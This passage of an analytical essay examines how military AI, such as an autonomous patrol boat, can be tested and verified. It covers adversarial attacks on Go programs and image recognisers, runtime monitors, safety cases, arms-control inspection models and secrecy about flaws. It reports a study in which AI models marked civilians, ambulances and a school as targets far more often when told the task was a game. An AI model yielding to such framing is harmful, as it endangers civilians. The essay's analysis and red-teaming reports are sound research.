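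| Version of the program | Search steps per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

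The nine-round defence did much better at 4,096 steps against the same attacker as in the row above. But a different attacker, the last one from the nine rounds, beat the same defender in 42% of games at 65,536 steps. The attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

Tseng and colleagues also found that any fixed attack was easy to defend against, and that each defence made the next attack harder to find. The attacker in these experiments could also play against a copy of the victim as often as he liked, which an enemy at sea would not be able to do. But Go is an easy case, with fixed rules, perfect information and an opponent who can only place a stone or pass. The patrol boat's opponents can use paint, smoke, flags, radio noise and borrowed trawlers.

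### Robustness in 2026

Later work has narrowed the problem but not removed it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes programs for a digital card game that were closely matched against each other but finished 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them, though this result comes from a single training run for each defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned by self-play in seven settings, mostly small forms of poker. An adversary that took away well-chosen options severely impaired their play, and longer training did not help them recover.

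*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary image-recognition models with all 186 entries in a public ranking of models hardened against attack. The entries date from 2024 or earlier. One test, CIFAR-10, uses tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. In its most common version, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. The most robust model gets only 75.3% of the images right under attack. Without an attack, it gets 93.6% right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes roughly 13 times as many errors. A real opponent could not alter the camera's pixels directly, but could make larger changes than the test allows.

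Defences against attacks that use physical objects are improving too. *ARMOR* (2026) tested detectors of vehicles seen from the air by putting a printed pattern on a real vehicle. The undefended detector's confidence that a car was present fell to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is certainty, while the defended detector's stayed at 0.75. In tests with motion blur, the defence still resisted the attack, but the defended detectors did worse than the undefended ones when there was no attack.

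Researchers have learned to distrust such results until someone has tried hard to break them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how one team evaded ten proposed detection methods, another broke seven of nine defences from a single conference in 2018, and a third broke all thirteen it tried from the following two years. The paper concludes that no current defence offers a good combination of scale, proof and practical robustness. A report that the boat withstood an attack therefore gives an inspector evidence about the attackers' skill and budget as well as about the boat.

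### Updates

Suppose the navy's engineers fix the glare problem with a better filter and a retrained model. The fix helps the fishing crews, but the inspector's 30,000 trials tested the old version. If the navy releases new software every month, it will replace the version under test six or seven times during her 208 days of testing.

Engineers use regression testing to check whether a software change has made a system worse, replaying recorded encounters through the new version. The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for new tests after a system changes, with automated tools where practicable. Replay works well for a recogniser that only labels images, but less well for a boat that manoeuvres, because a trawler in a recording does not swerve when the boat does something new. Engineers who consult the same recordings before every release also gradually tune the model to pass them.

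When a system is updated, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much of the earlier test evidence still applies. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on KataGo at one stage of its training could fail at another, which suggests that its weaknesses changed as it learned. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) point out that an unexpected output from one component can cause errors in others, and that the cause is then difficult to trace. A new camera can therefore invalidate earlier tests of the steering software, even if that software has not changed.

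In a war where the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, the navy can't solve the problem by freezing the software. It has to choose between a version it has tested and one that fits current conditions.

### The same task under another description

Systems built on commercial language models pose a further difficulty because they take instructions in ordinary language. The wording of a request is therefore one of the conditions to test, and a request can be worded in an unlimited number of ways.

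Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study published on 17 November by a company that evaluates AI models, measured how much the wording can matter. The researchers gave models three tasks. In the first, the models marked targets in drone images, most of them generated, including views of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. In the second, the models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images. When they reported people, strikes followed, and the models then saw the casualties. The third task used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

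The researchers also gave the models the same kinds of task as part of a video game. The study covered 14 models from eight developers, with 32 trials per condition in the Minab test (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). About half of the models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, 2026). The drone figures below are from Wilkins, *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026).

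| Model | Task | Plain request | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target in drone images | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target in drone images | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the Minab school | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked the Minab school | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marked the Minab school | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Marked the Minab school | 0% | 34% |

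The drone rows count any target the models marked, including legitimate ones such as a tank, so they measure willingness to mark targets, not error. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, but 92% is not how often they did so. In the battlefield survey, most models continued after seeing casualties, and the researchers could usually get those that stopped to resume by telling them the task was a game.

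The Minab rows bear more directly on assurance. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed, since the step from 69% to 72% is one extra trial out of 32, but the three OpenAI models changed a great deal. An inspector who tested one of them with 32 plain requests would never have seen it mark the school, and by the 3/n rule she could have said that it does so less than about 9% of the time. When the request was framed as a game, the rate was 28% or more. Her arithmetic would have been correct, but 30,000 more plain requests would not have uncovered the problem. A military trial is also a kind of game, with invented enemies and no casualties. If a model's output depends on such cues, its behaviour in a trial is weak evidence about its behaviour in a war.

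Vals AI did not test how accurately the models would find targets in a working weapon, whether their answers complied with the law of war, or how they would perform in real US military workflows. It also did not ask for decisions to strike, which models typically refuse to make. When the study appeared, such models were also too slow and needed too much computing power to steer live attacks. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that the examples broke its usage rules and that it was working on more safeguards. OpenAI said it was preparing updates that cover drones.

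A military customer might see the table the opposite way. For an officer who wants armoured vehicles marked, a model that complies with 6% of plain requests is broken, and the game framing fixes it. But the officer also needs to know what the model will do before he words the order. This problem doesn't affect the patrol boat's recogniser, which takes no written instructions, but it does affect the software on commanders' screens. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from exactly this kind of software, which helps people select and rank targets today.

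### Proofs, monitors and safety cases

Besides counting trials, engineers can build confidence in a system through formal proof. They write a property as a mathematical statement and show that the program satisfies it for every possible input. The patrol boat's gun lock is a good candidate because its logic is small and "the gun stays locked until the operator has accepted control" is easy to state exactly. A proof would cover every sequence of messages the lock could receive, including those an attacker might invent, which no number of trials could do.

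Such a proof would not cover a broken switch or a forged message from the operator's console, unless the engineers had included these in their mathematical description. There is also no formula for what a trawler looks like, so nobody can prove that the boat recognises trawlers. The nearest thing to a proof for image models is a certificate that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer to a particular image. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the best-known type usually covers only changes too small for a person to notice, and takes a lot of computing power. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, describes defence in general as a game of cat and mouse in which the attacker needs only one route that the defender overlooked. A certificate against small pixel changes does not protect against the flare or the cardboard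 box.

A runtime monitor is a second, simpler program that checks the first while it runs and intervenes when something crosses a limit. A monitor can apply the boat's handover rule for low sun by computing the sun's angle from the time and the boat's position, without relying on the recognition model.

Monitors can also reduce the number of trials needed. If the recogniser fails less than once in 100 encounters, and the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of those failures, the pair fails less than once in 10,000. Supporting each of the first two figures takes about 300 failure-free trials, while testing the pair directly would take about 30,000. But this only works if the failures are independent. A monitor that uses the same camera as the recogniser will be blinded by the same glare. A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence can miss errors made with high confidence, as when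 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99% in a game it went on to lose. The monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. Handing over to an operator works if the radio link is up and the operator is awake. Holding fire is safe for the fishermen, but perhaps not for a boat under attack.

A safety case brings all this evidence together in one written argument. Its main claim might be, for example, that the boat is acceptably safe to patrol this anchorage in daylight. Narrower claims about the gun lock, the recogniser, the monitor and the crew's training support it, each with its proof, trial record or analysis, and with its assumptions spelled out. An inspector can then challenge the argument at its weakest point without repeating all of it. But a safety case adds no new evidence, and the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol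 aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Its writers had assumed that the aircraft must be safe because of its long record.

### The case for narrow use

Many test engineers accept all of this and still think assurance is feasible if testers ask whether one function is reliable enough for one job in stated conditions, rather than whether the whole system is reliable in general. The boat's rule already takes this form, since it sets limits on sun and waves. If the navy also restricted the boat to clear daylight and two types of vessel, the inspector's 108 combinations might fall to four, and 120,000 trials without a failure would cover them. Testers could run that many with several boats and a good simulator.

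Conn and colleagues propose that developers of any military system list each of its autonomous capabilities, much as aviation does for aircraft. Each entry would give the capability's intended use, its known risks, how it interacts with the others and who is responsible at each stage. Face recognition for targeting would then get much heavier treatment than route planning. They concede that detailed test data is slow and expensive to collect, and that people will disguise themselves once they know a machine is looking for them.

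Driverless taxis are the usual example of success. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that Waymo's cars work because the company collected driving data over millions of miles and tested rigorously with human oversight, but that they still run only in limited, carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons, and it would be harder because a taxi produces evidence about its driving every day it works. Each vessel an autonomous patrol boat passes can provide some evidence of how well it recognises vessels, but the boat almost never has cause to fire, so its patrols provide little evidence of how it would make that decision.

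AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* finds a lack of evidence that military AI complies with basic principles of safety engineering. Fujimoto, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and colleagues (2026) write that current methods cannot guarantee reliable control of the risks from the most capable models in military use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called such models "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, uses this admission to criticise Anthropic. She argues that models too unreliable to act alone are also too unreliable to advise, because people tend to accept what a machine proposes. Her argument goes too far if the people being advised catch enough errors, but someone would also have to measure how many they catch under pressure.

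These objections are strongest against general-purpose models and weakest against small functions with hard limits. The dispute about bounded use is mainly about whether the bounds will hold. A commander short of ships may send the boat out in fog, and an opponent can look for weaknesses within the permitted conditions, such as at noon on a calm day. Bounds help most where targets are naturally distinct from bystanders. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at twice the speed of sound, so a system that shoots only at such objects is unlikely to confuse the two, although fielded weapons have made mistakes even in this setting. Targets and bystanders are not so distinct in an anchorage beside a fishing ground.

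## Why do rival states refuse to let each other check?

The government across the water from the patrol boat would like proof that the boat fires only when fired upon. In return, that government could open its own boats to inspection by the patrol boat's navy. Both sides would gain, since neither wants a war over a dead fisherman, yet rivals rarely make such exchanges. Thorough inspection would expose cheating, so a state that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to ask for inspections. The usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, therefore doesn't explain why states refuse them.

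Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rival states refuse inspections because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection that reassures one side may also show it how to beat the other. They built a bargaining model to work out when this trade-off makes agreement impossible.

### The model

Two states are in dispute, perhaps over fishing grounds. One, the arming state, could develop a new weapon, and the other, the monitor, wants to know whether it is doing so. They bargain in rounds. In each round, the monitor either offers a way to divide the disputed benefits or ends the bargaining with a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability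 λ. Success becomes public at once, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Both states value a benefit in the next round at a fraction δ of the same benefit now.

In an arms control agreement, the arming state refrains from arming and the monitor rewards it with better offers, which it withdraws if it discovers cheating. The agreement saves the two sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and S is the value of that saving. G is what the arming state gains from successful cheating, compared with what it gets if the monitor catches it. An agreement without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, is possible only if

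> δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted gain from success times the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most the arming state can expect to lose by cheating. It loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows it cheated, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices.

The paper leaves the model in symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 4. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.18 + 0.72τ, which equals the temptation when τ is about 0.61. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of τ needed to deter cheating the transparency requirement. Detection can deter cheating without being certain. At τ = 0.61, a state that kept cheating would get its weapon before the monitor caught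 it about 29% of the time, which is too rarely to justify losing the agreement. The minimum depends heavily on how fast a cheat can arm. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.25, τ must be at least 0.85.

Spies and satellites can sometimes achieve this level of detection without the arming state's cooperation. If they cannot, the arming state has to admit inspectors, who raise τ but also see other things, such as the layout of a base, that would help the monitor in a war. Above some level of τ, the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, so the security requirement is that τ stays below that level.

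The same numbers show how little the monitor may learn. If the disputed benefits are worth 1 per round, they are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 over all rounds. Suppose that a conflict now would leave the monitor with 6 and the arming state with 3 and destroy the remaining 1, which is the S above. With its new weapon, the arming state would get 7 from a conflict, hence G = 4. If W is what the monitor would get from a conflict after inspections, Coe and Vaynman's condition becomes

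> 1 + δW − k + δ[7λ + 3(1 − λ)] ≤ 10

The left side is the sum of what the monitor could get by fighting with what it has learned and what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 is the current round, which the two states have already shared. The condition holds only if W is at most about 6.3, so it fails if inspections raise the monitor's prospects from 6 to more than that.

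How much detection the two states can get within that allowance depends on what they want to limit. An inspector can measure the length of a warship's hull from the quay with every hatch shut, but has to open up the ship's targeting software to learn much about what it can do. Suppose detection can reach 0.8 for the hull but only 0.4 for the software before the monitor learns so much that it would rather fight (both ceilings are invented). If detection must reach at least 0.61 to deter cheating in either case, any level from 0.61 to 0.8 supports an agreement on the hull, but no level supports one on the software, because the monitor would rather fight before detection got that high. Inspections also change the punishments available to the monitor, which would shift the 0.61 slightly.

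An honest state would refuse software inspections under these conditions, just as a cheating state would. A state's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a forbidden weapon.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

The United States took Iraq's refusals of inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons programmes. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War of 1991, so Washington wanted intrusive inspections to be sure that it had stopped. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. But the office that concealed its weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory. Inspectors who searched them would learn how to reach him, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger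 that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq could have proved its compliance without exposing the regime to attack, it would have had no reason to resist, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The tapes support the first claim better than the second, which assumes that Washington would have accepted inspections that found nothing.

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Limits on armies and air forces failed. Factories and airliners could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to see how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the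 cupboard". If France had seen how little Britain had, the British promise to defend it against Germany would have lost its value. Britain was hiding a weakness, as the navy would be with the patrol boat's glare problem, rather than a secret weapon or a breach of any rule.

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an American proposal for a missile freeze that depended on inspections. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, but not the missiles hidden inside them. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night, so it needed inspectors. American negotiators first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*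 records that officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets into a breakfast cereal factory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, such as a sensor at one Soviet factory that could tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one without anyone opening the canister. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorder, and that revealing it would be embarrassing but would not help the Americans win a war.

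These cases fit the model well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and judged the severity of the trade-off largely from officials' statements about inspections, which are not always sincere. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad. The arms races in the three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but they are not a random sample of negotiations.

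### Technologies that look civilian

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ran a broader test on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period to give 29 cases. They rated each case on two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would see.

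| | Few other uses | Used throughout forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits without inspectors |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from about 1970: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone. Anti-satellite weapons fall there, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. An inspector who got close enough to tell whether a spacecraft was a weapon would have seen some of the most sensitive equipment either side owned. Of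 the five technologies in this corner, only biological weapons are banned by treaty, and that treaty has no standing verification system.

The two studies disagree about what made SALT I possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had changed. In 1964, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads, but by the early 1970s the military ones sat in silos that looked nothing like a space centre. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors alone would not have been enough, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to monitor software from a distance.

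Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone even after states learn what it can do in war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly calls AI a general-purpose capability and argues that the old method of counting weapons and capping their number does not suit it (NIPP, 2026). This problem applies more to AI in general than to an armed patrol boat. Anyone with binoculars can see the boat's gun, and a treaty could limit the number of such boats, but nobody can recognise the software from outside.

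### Why software is a hard case

Two boats with identical hulls can run different software, and a satellite photograph will not show the difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the INF missiles, which could be checked with a sensor at the factory gate. AI has no accepted equivalent of that sensor, and methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. In the model, spies and satellites alone therefore give a low τ, so an agreement needs inspectors.

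Software also changes quickly. A navy can load a forbidden version in an afternoon, after the inspector has left, whereas a shipyard needs years to lengthen a hull. In the model, this means a higher λ, so the 0.61 in the comparison with the hull understates the detection that software requires. At λ = 0.25, the two states would need detection of 0.85.

The files that an inspector would need also contain other secrets. The boat's logs show its patrol routes as well as its decisions, and the images used to train its recogniser show what its cameras can and cannot make out. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes two problems. An inspector may pick up information that has nothing to do with the agreement, and the inspected state can reduce this risk with tools that record only what the agreement requires. But sometimes the information that proves compliance is also what the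 enemy needs, and no tool can remove that trade-off. The patrol routes are an example of the first problem, and the error rate in low sun is an example of the second if the agreement limits it.

Even when a monitor uses tools that record less, the inspected state has to be sure that they do, and the monitor may have to reveal how its equipment works to prove it. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI makes this problem worse because it can extract more from the same data. A log that seems harmless today may reveal a weakness when analysed with software available in five years. A cautious state therefore releases less, the monitor becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the inspected state grows more suspicious. Daley is writing about agreements to monitor the training of the most advanced AI models, but the same cycle would occur with logs from a patrol boat.

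The required level of detection is partly a political choice. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. In a real negotiation, opponents of an agreement can keep raising the minimum of 0.61, even though it looks like an objective figure.

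### Rules about behaviour

Coe and Vaynman's model concerns limits on arming, such as a cap on missiles or a ban on building a bomb. Behaviour standards differ from such limits in several ways, some of which make agreement easier.

Other states can often see whether a system is following a rule, such as the boat's rule against firing first, without inspecting any code. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that states facing a technology in the dead zone should try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. They acknowledge that states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

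A neighbour who wants to know beforehand how the boat will behave has to look inside it, so the trade-off between transparency and secrecy applies again. Checking compliance with a rule about something that happens inside the system also requires looking inside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of states that want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. As with the Altius drone, a witness cannot tell this from outside.

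The model also assumes that cheating is deliberate. Its monitor sometimes misses real cheating but never raises a false alarm about a state that has not armed. An autonomous system, however, can break a rule that its owner wants it to follow. The fleet of 50 boats described earlier would fire on somebody by mistake about every ten days. If the neighbour treated every such shot as a deliberate breach, the agreement would not last two weeks, but if it excused them all as accidents, the navy could attack at will and blame the software. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results but that a high one makes an agreement harder to sustain, since a state may then be punished even though it complied. To tell an accident from an attack, the neighbour would want the boat's logs and test results, which are what the navy is least willing to show.

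### Does a large shared danger make imperfect checking good enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states need not solve the trade-off perfectly when both sides have enough to fear. They consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They assume, for the sake of argument, that such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival might then start a war to stop the project, the builder might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it might take over their own country. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built it, and would race only if it expected the other to.

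Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument only works with the values given here.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Verification would only have to make each side slightly confident that the other will hold back, and states might accept some loss of secrets for a treaty that valuable.

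Coe and Vaynman's inequality gives a similar result. If the saving S grows by a third and nothing else changes, the required detection falls from 0.61 to 0.40, which is just within the invented ceiling for targeting software. If S doubles, the required detection falls to 0.18.

But a decisive weapon would also raise the gain from cheating. If S and G both double, the required chance of detection is 0.68, slightly higher than at the start. The argument therefore works only if winning the race is dangerous for the winner, and governments may not believe that it is. Daley points out that a state has no reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly. James Fearon, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. If he is right, both the gain from winning and the danger would be smaller.

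The argument applies poorly to ordinary military AI. A navy that secretly fields better targeting software than an agreement allows gains an edge and does not risk losing control of its country. Suppose that holding back together is worth 3 to each state and cheating alone is worth 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. Holding back is then worth 3p and cheating 1 + 3p, so cheating is better however much a state trusts its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a state keeps its word only if it expects to be punished for breaking it, so the monitor must be able to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and they leave military drones to separate agreements. Their hopes for verification also depend on huge data centres that satellites can see and that states can keep apart from their military computers, whereas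 the patrol boat's software runs on a computer below deck.

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning fits rules against accidents much better. A navy gains almost nothing from a boat that shoots at trawlers. If G is 1 instead of 4, the temptation in their inequality falls to 0.08, while the expected loss from cheating is 0.18 even when τ is zero. In peacetime, two rivals could then keep a rule against firing first without inspections. In a crisis, a surprise shot at the neighbour's flagship might be worth a lot, so G would rise just when the neighbour most needed to know what the boat would do.

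## When does secrecy about a weakness protect a force, and when does it mislead it?

A crisis is when the neighbour most needs to know how the patrol boat will behave, and also when the navy has most to lose by revealing where the boat fails. The navy has good reasons to hide the glare problem from the neighbour, but it is harder to say whether it should also hide the problem from most of its own officers.

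### The case for secrecy

An enemy can use a disclosed flaw at once, but repairing it takes much longer. A rival officer who reads about the glare on Monday can attack at dawn on Tuesday. The navy's engineers have to film vessels in low sun, label the images, retrain the model, repeat the trials and install the new version on every boat, which could take months. They may have to do this more than once. After KataGo's developers trained their Go program against the ring attack, attacking programs that had been given more training still beat it.

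A single flaw can also affect more than one system. Researchers have known for over a decade that an image designed to fool one recognition model often fools others trained on similar data. If the navy uses related models in its drones and harbour cameras, or an ally has bought the same boat, publishing a weakness in one system may help an attacker against all of them.

Predictability carries a risk because the enemy can also use it. If the navy published the boat's recognition model, an opponent could run it on a computer, try a million combinations of paint, angle and light, and go to sea with the one that worked. Without a copy, the enemy has to experiment on real boats, where every attempt takes hours and the crew may notice. Even a sensible safety rule is useful to an attacker who knows it. If the boat's gun stays locked at dawn until an operator accepts control, the attacker knows to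 jam the operator's radio at dawn.

These are all reasons to keep the flaw from enemies. The navy also keeps it from its own people, because anyone who knows a secret may leak it.

### When states conceal and when they reveal

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied the related choice of whether to reveal a secret military advantage. Green and Long (2017) note in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after an enemy learns about them. Other advantages, which they call clandestine capabilities, may stop working altogether. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines and kept this secret. Then a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

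However, a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so a state sometimes gains by revealing it. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this happens more often in a long peacetime rivalry than scholars had assumed. They argue that the decision depends on whether the state has, or could develop, another way of doing the same job, and on how well the rival could respond.

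According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington kept quiet because the programme had no substitute and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, which were likely to resist a major overhaul.

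A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* argues that well-chosen revelations, such as those of the B-2 and F-117, can lead a rival to waste money.

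The evidence for Green and Long's theory is suggestive. Their 2019 article tests it on one extended case, Cold War anti-submarine warfare, and some of the other examples rely on accounts by spies or people who ran the operations.

A navy gains no deterrence by announcing a flaw in its own boat. The rival's response still matters, because the rival may exploit the flaw before the navy can repair it. Secrecy achieves little if the navy can fix the flaw within a week and an enemy would need a year to exploit it, but it helps a lot if the enemy needs a day and the repair takes six months, at least until the repair is finished. The US government weighs similar questions when it decides whether to tell software makers about flaws its agencies have found.

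Green and Long's cases also suggest that a force may not know when an enemy has discovered its flaw. The Soviet navy was sending out submarines that its enemy could follow, and the enemy had good reason not to reveal this. A rival who discovered the glare problem would probably wait for a war to exploit it, so years without an attack at sunrise do not show that the problem is still secret.

### How long the secret lasts

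The case for secrecy is weaker if the enemy can find the flaw on its own. Suppose the repair takes six months, and telling all the crews about the glare adds five percentage points to the monthly chance that the enemy learns of it. If the total monthly chance is q, the probability that the enemy still doesn't know after six months is (1 − q)^6.

| Enemy's monthly chance of finding the flaw unaided | Secret survives if only the engineers know | Secret survives if the crews know too |
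|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 65% |
| 20% | 26% | 18% |

When independent discovery is unlikely, not telling the crews about the weakness raises the chance of keeping it secret by 24 percentage points. When independent discovery is likely, it raises that chance by only 8 points, because the secret will probably get out anyway. Either way, the crews trust the boat at dawn for six months when they should not.

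AI is making independent discovery of weaknesses more likely, at least in ordinary software. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, by routes nobody had deliberately planted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the highest category, "Elite".

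Such abilities soon spread beyond the leading companies. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later measured a narrower gap. It cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances as quickly.

Faster discovery helps defenders too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the volunteers and companies that develop the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. But Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale "once unimaginable". Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, but attackers who were saving the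 flaws they found for later use would leave no sign of them.

A dispute over encryption in late 2026 shows a government trying to keep a weakness secret while it arranges a repair. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told US officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The secret held for months. In December the National Security Agency publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. Officials thus published the remedy but withheld the method of attack. The patrol boat's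 navy could do something similar by ordering crews to take over at dawn without telling them why, although the order would hint at the reason.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes care in disclosing such discoveries but opposes slowing the research. It argues that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that confidence in a code should come from its surviving rigorous scrutiny.

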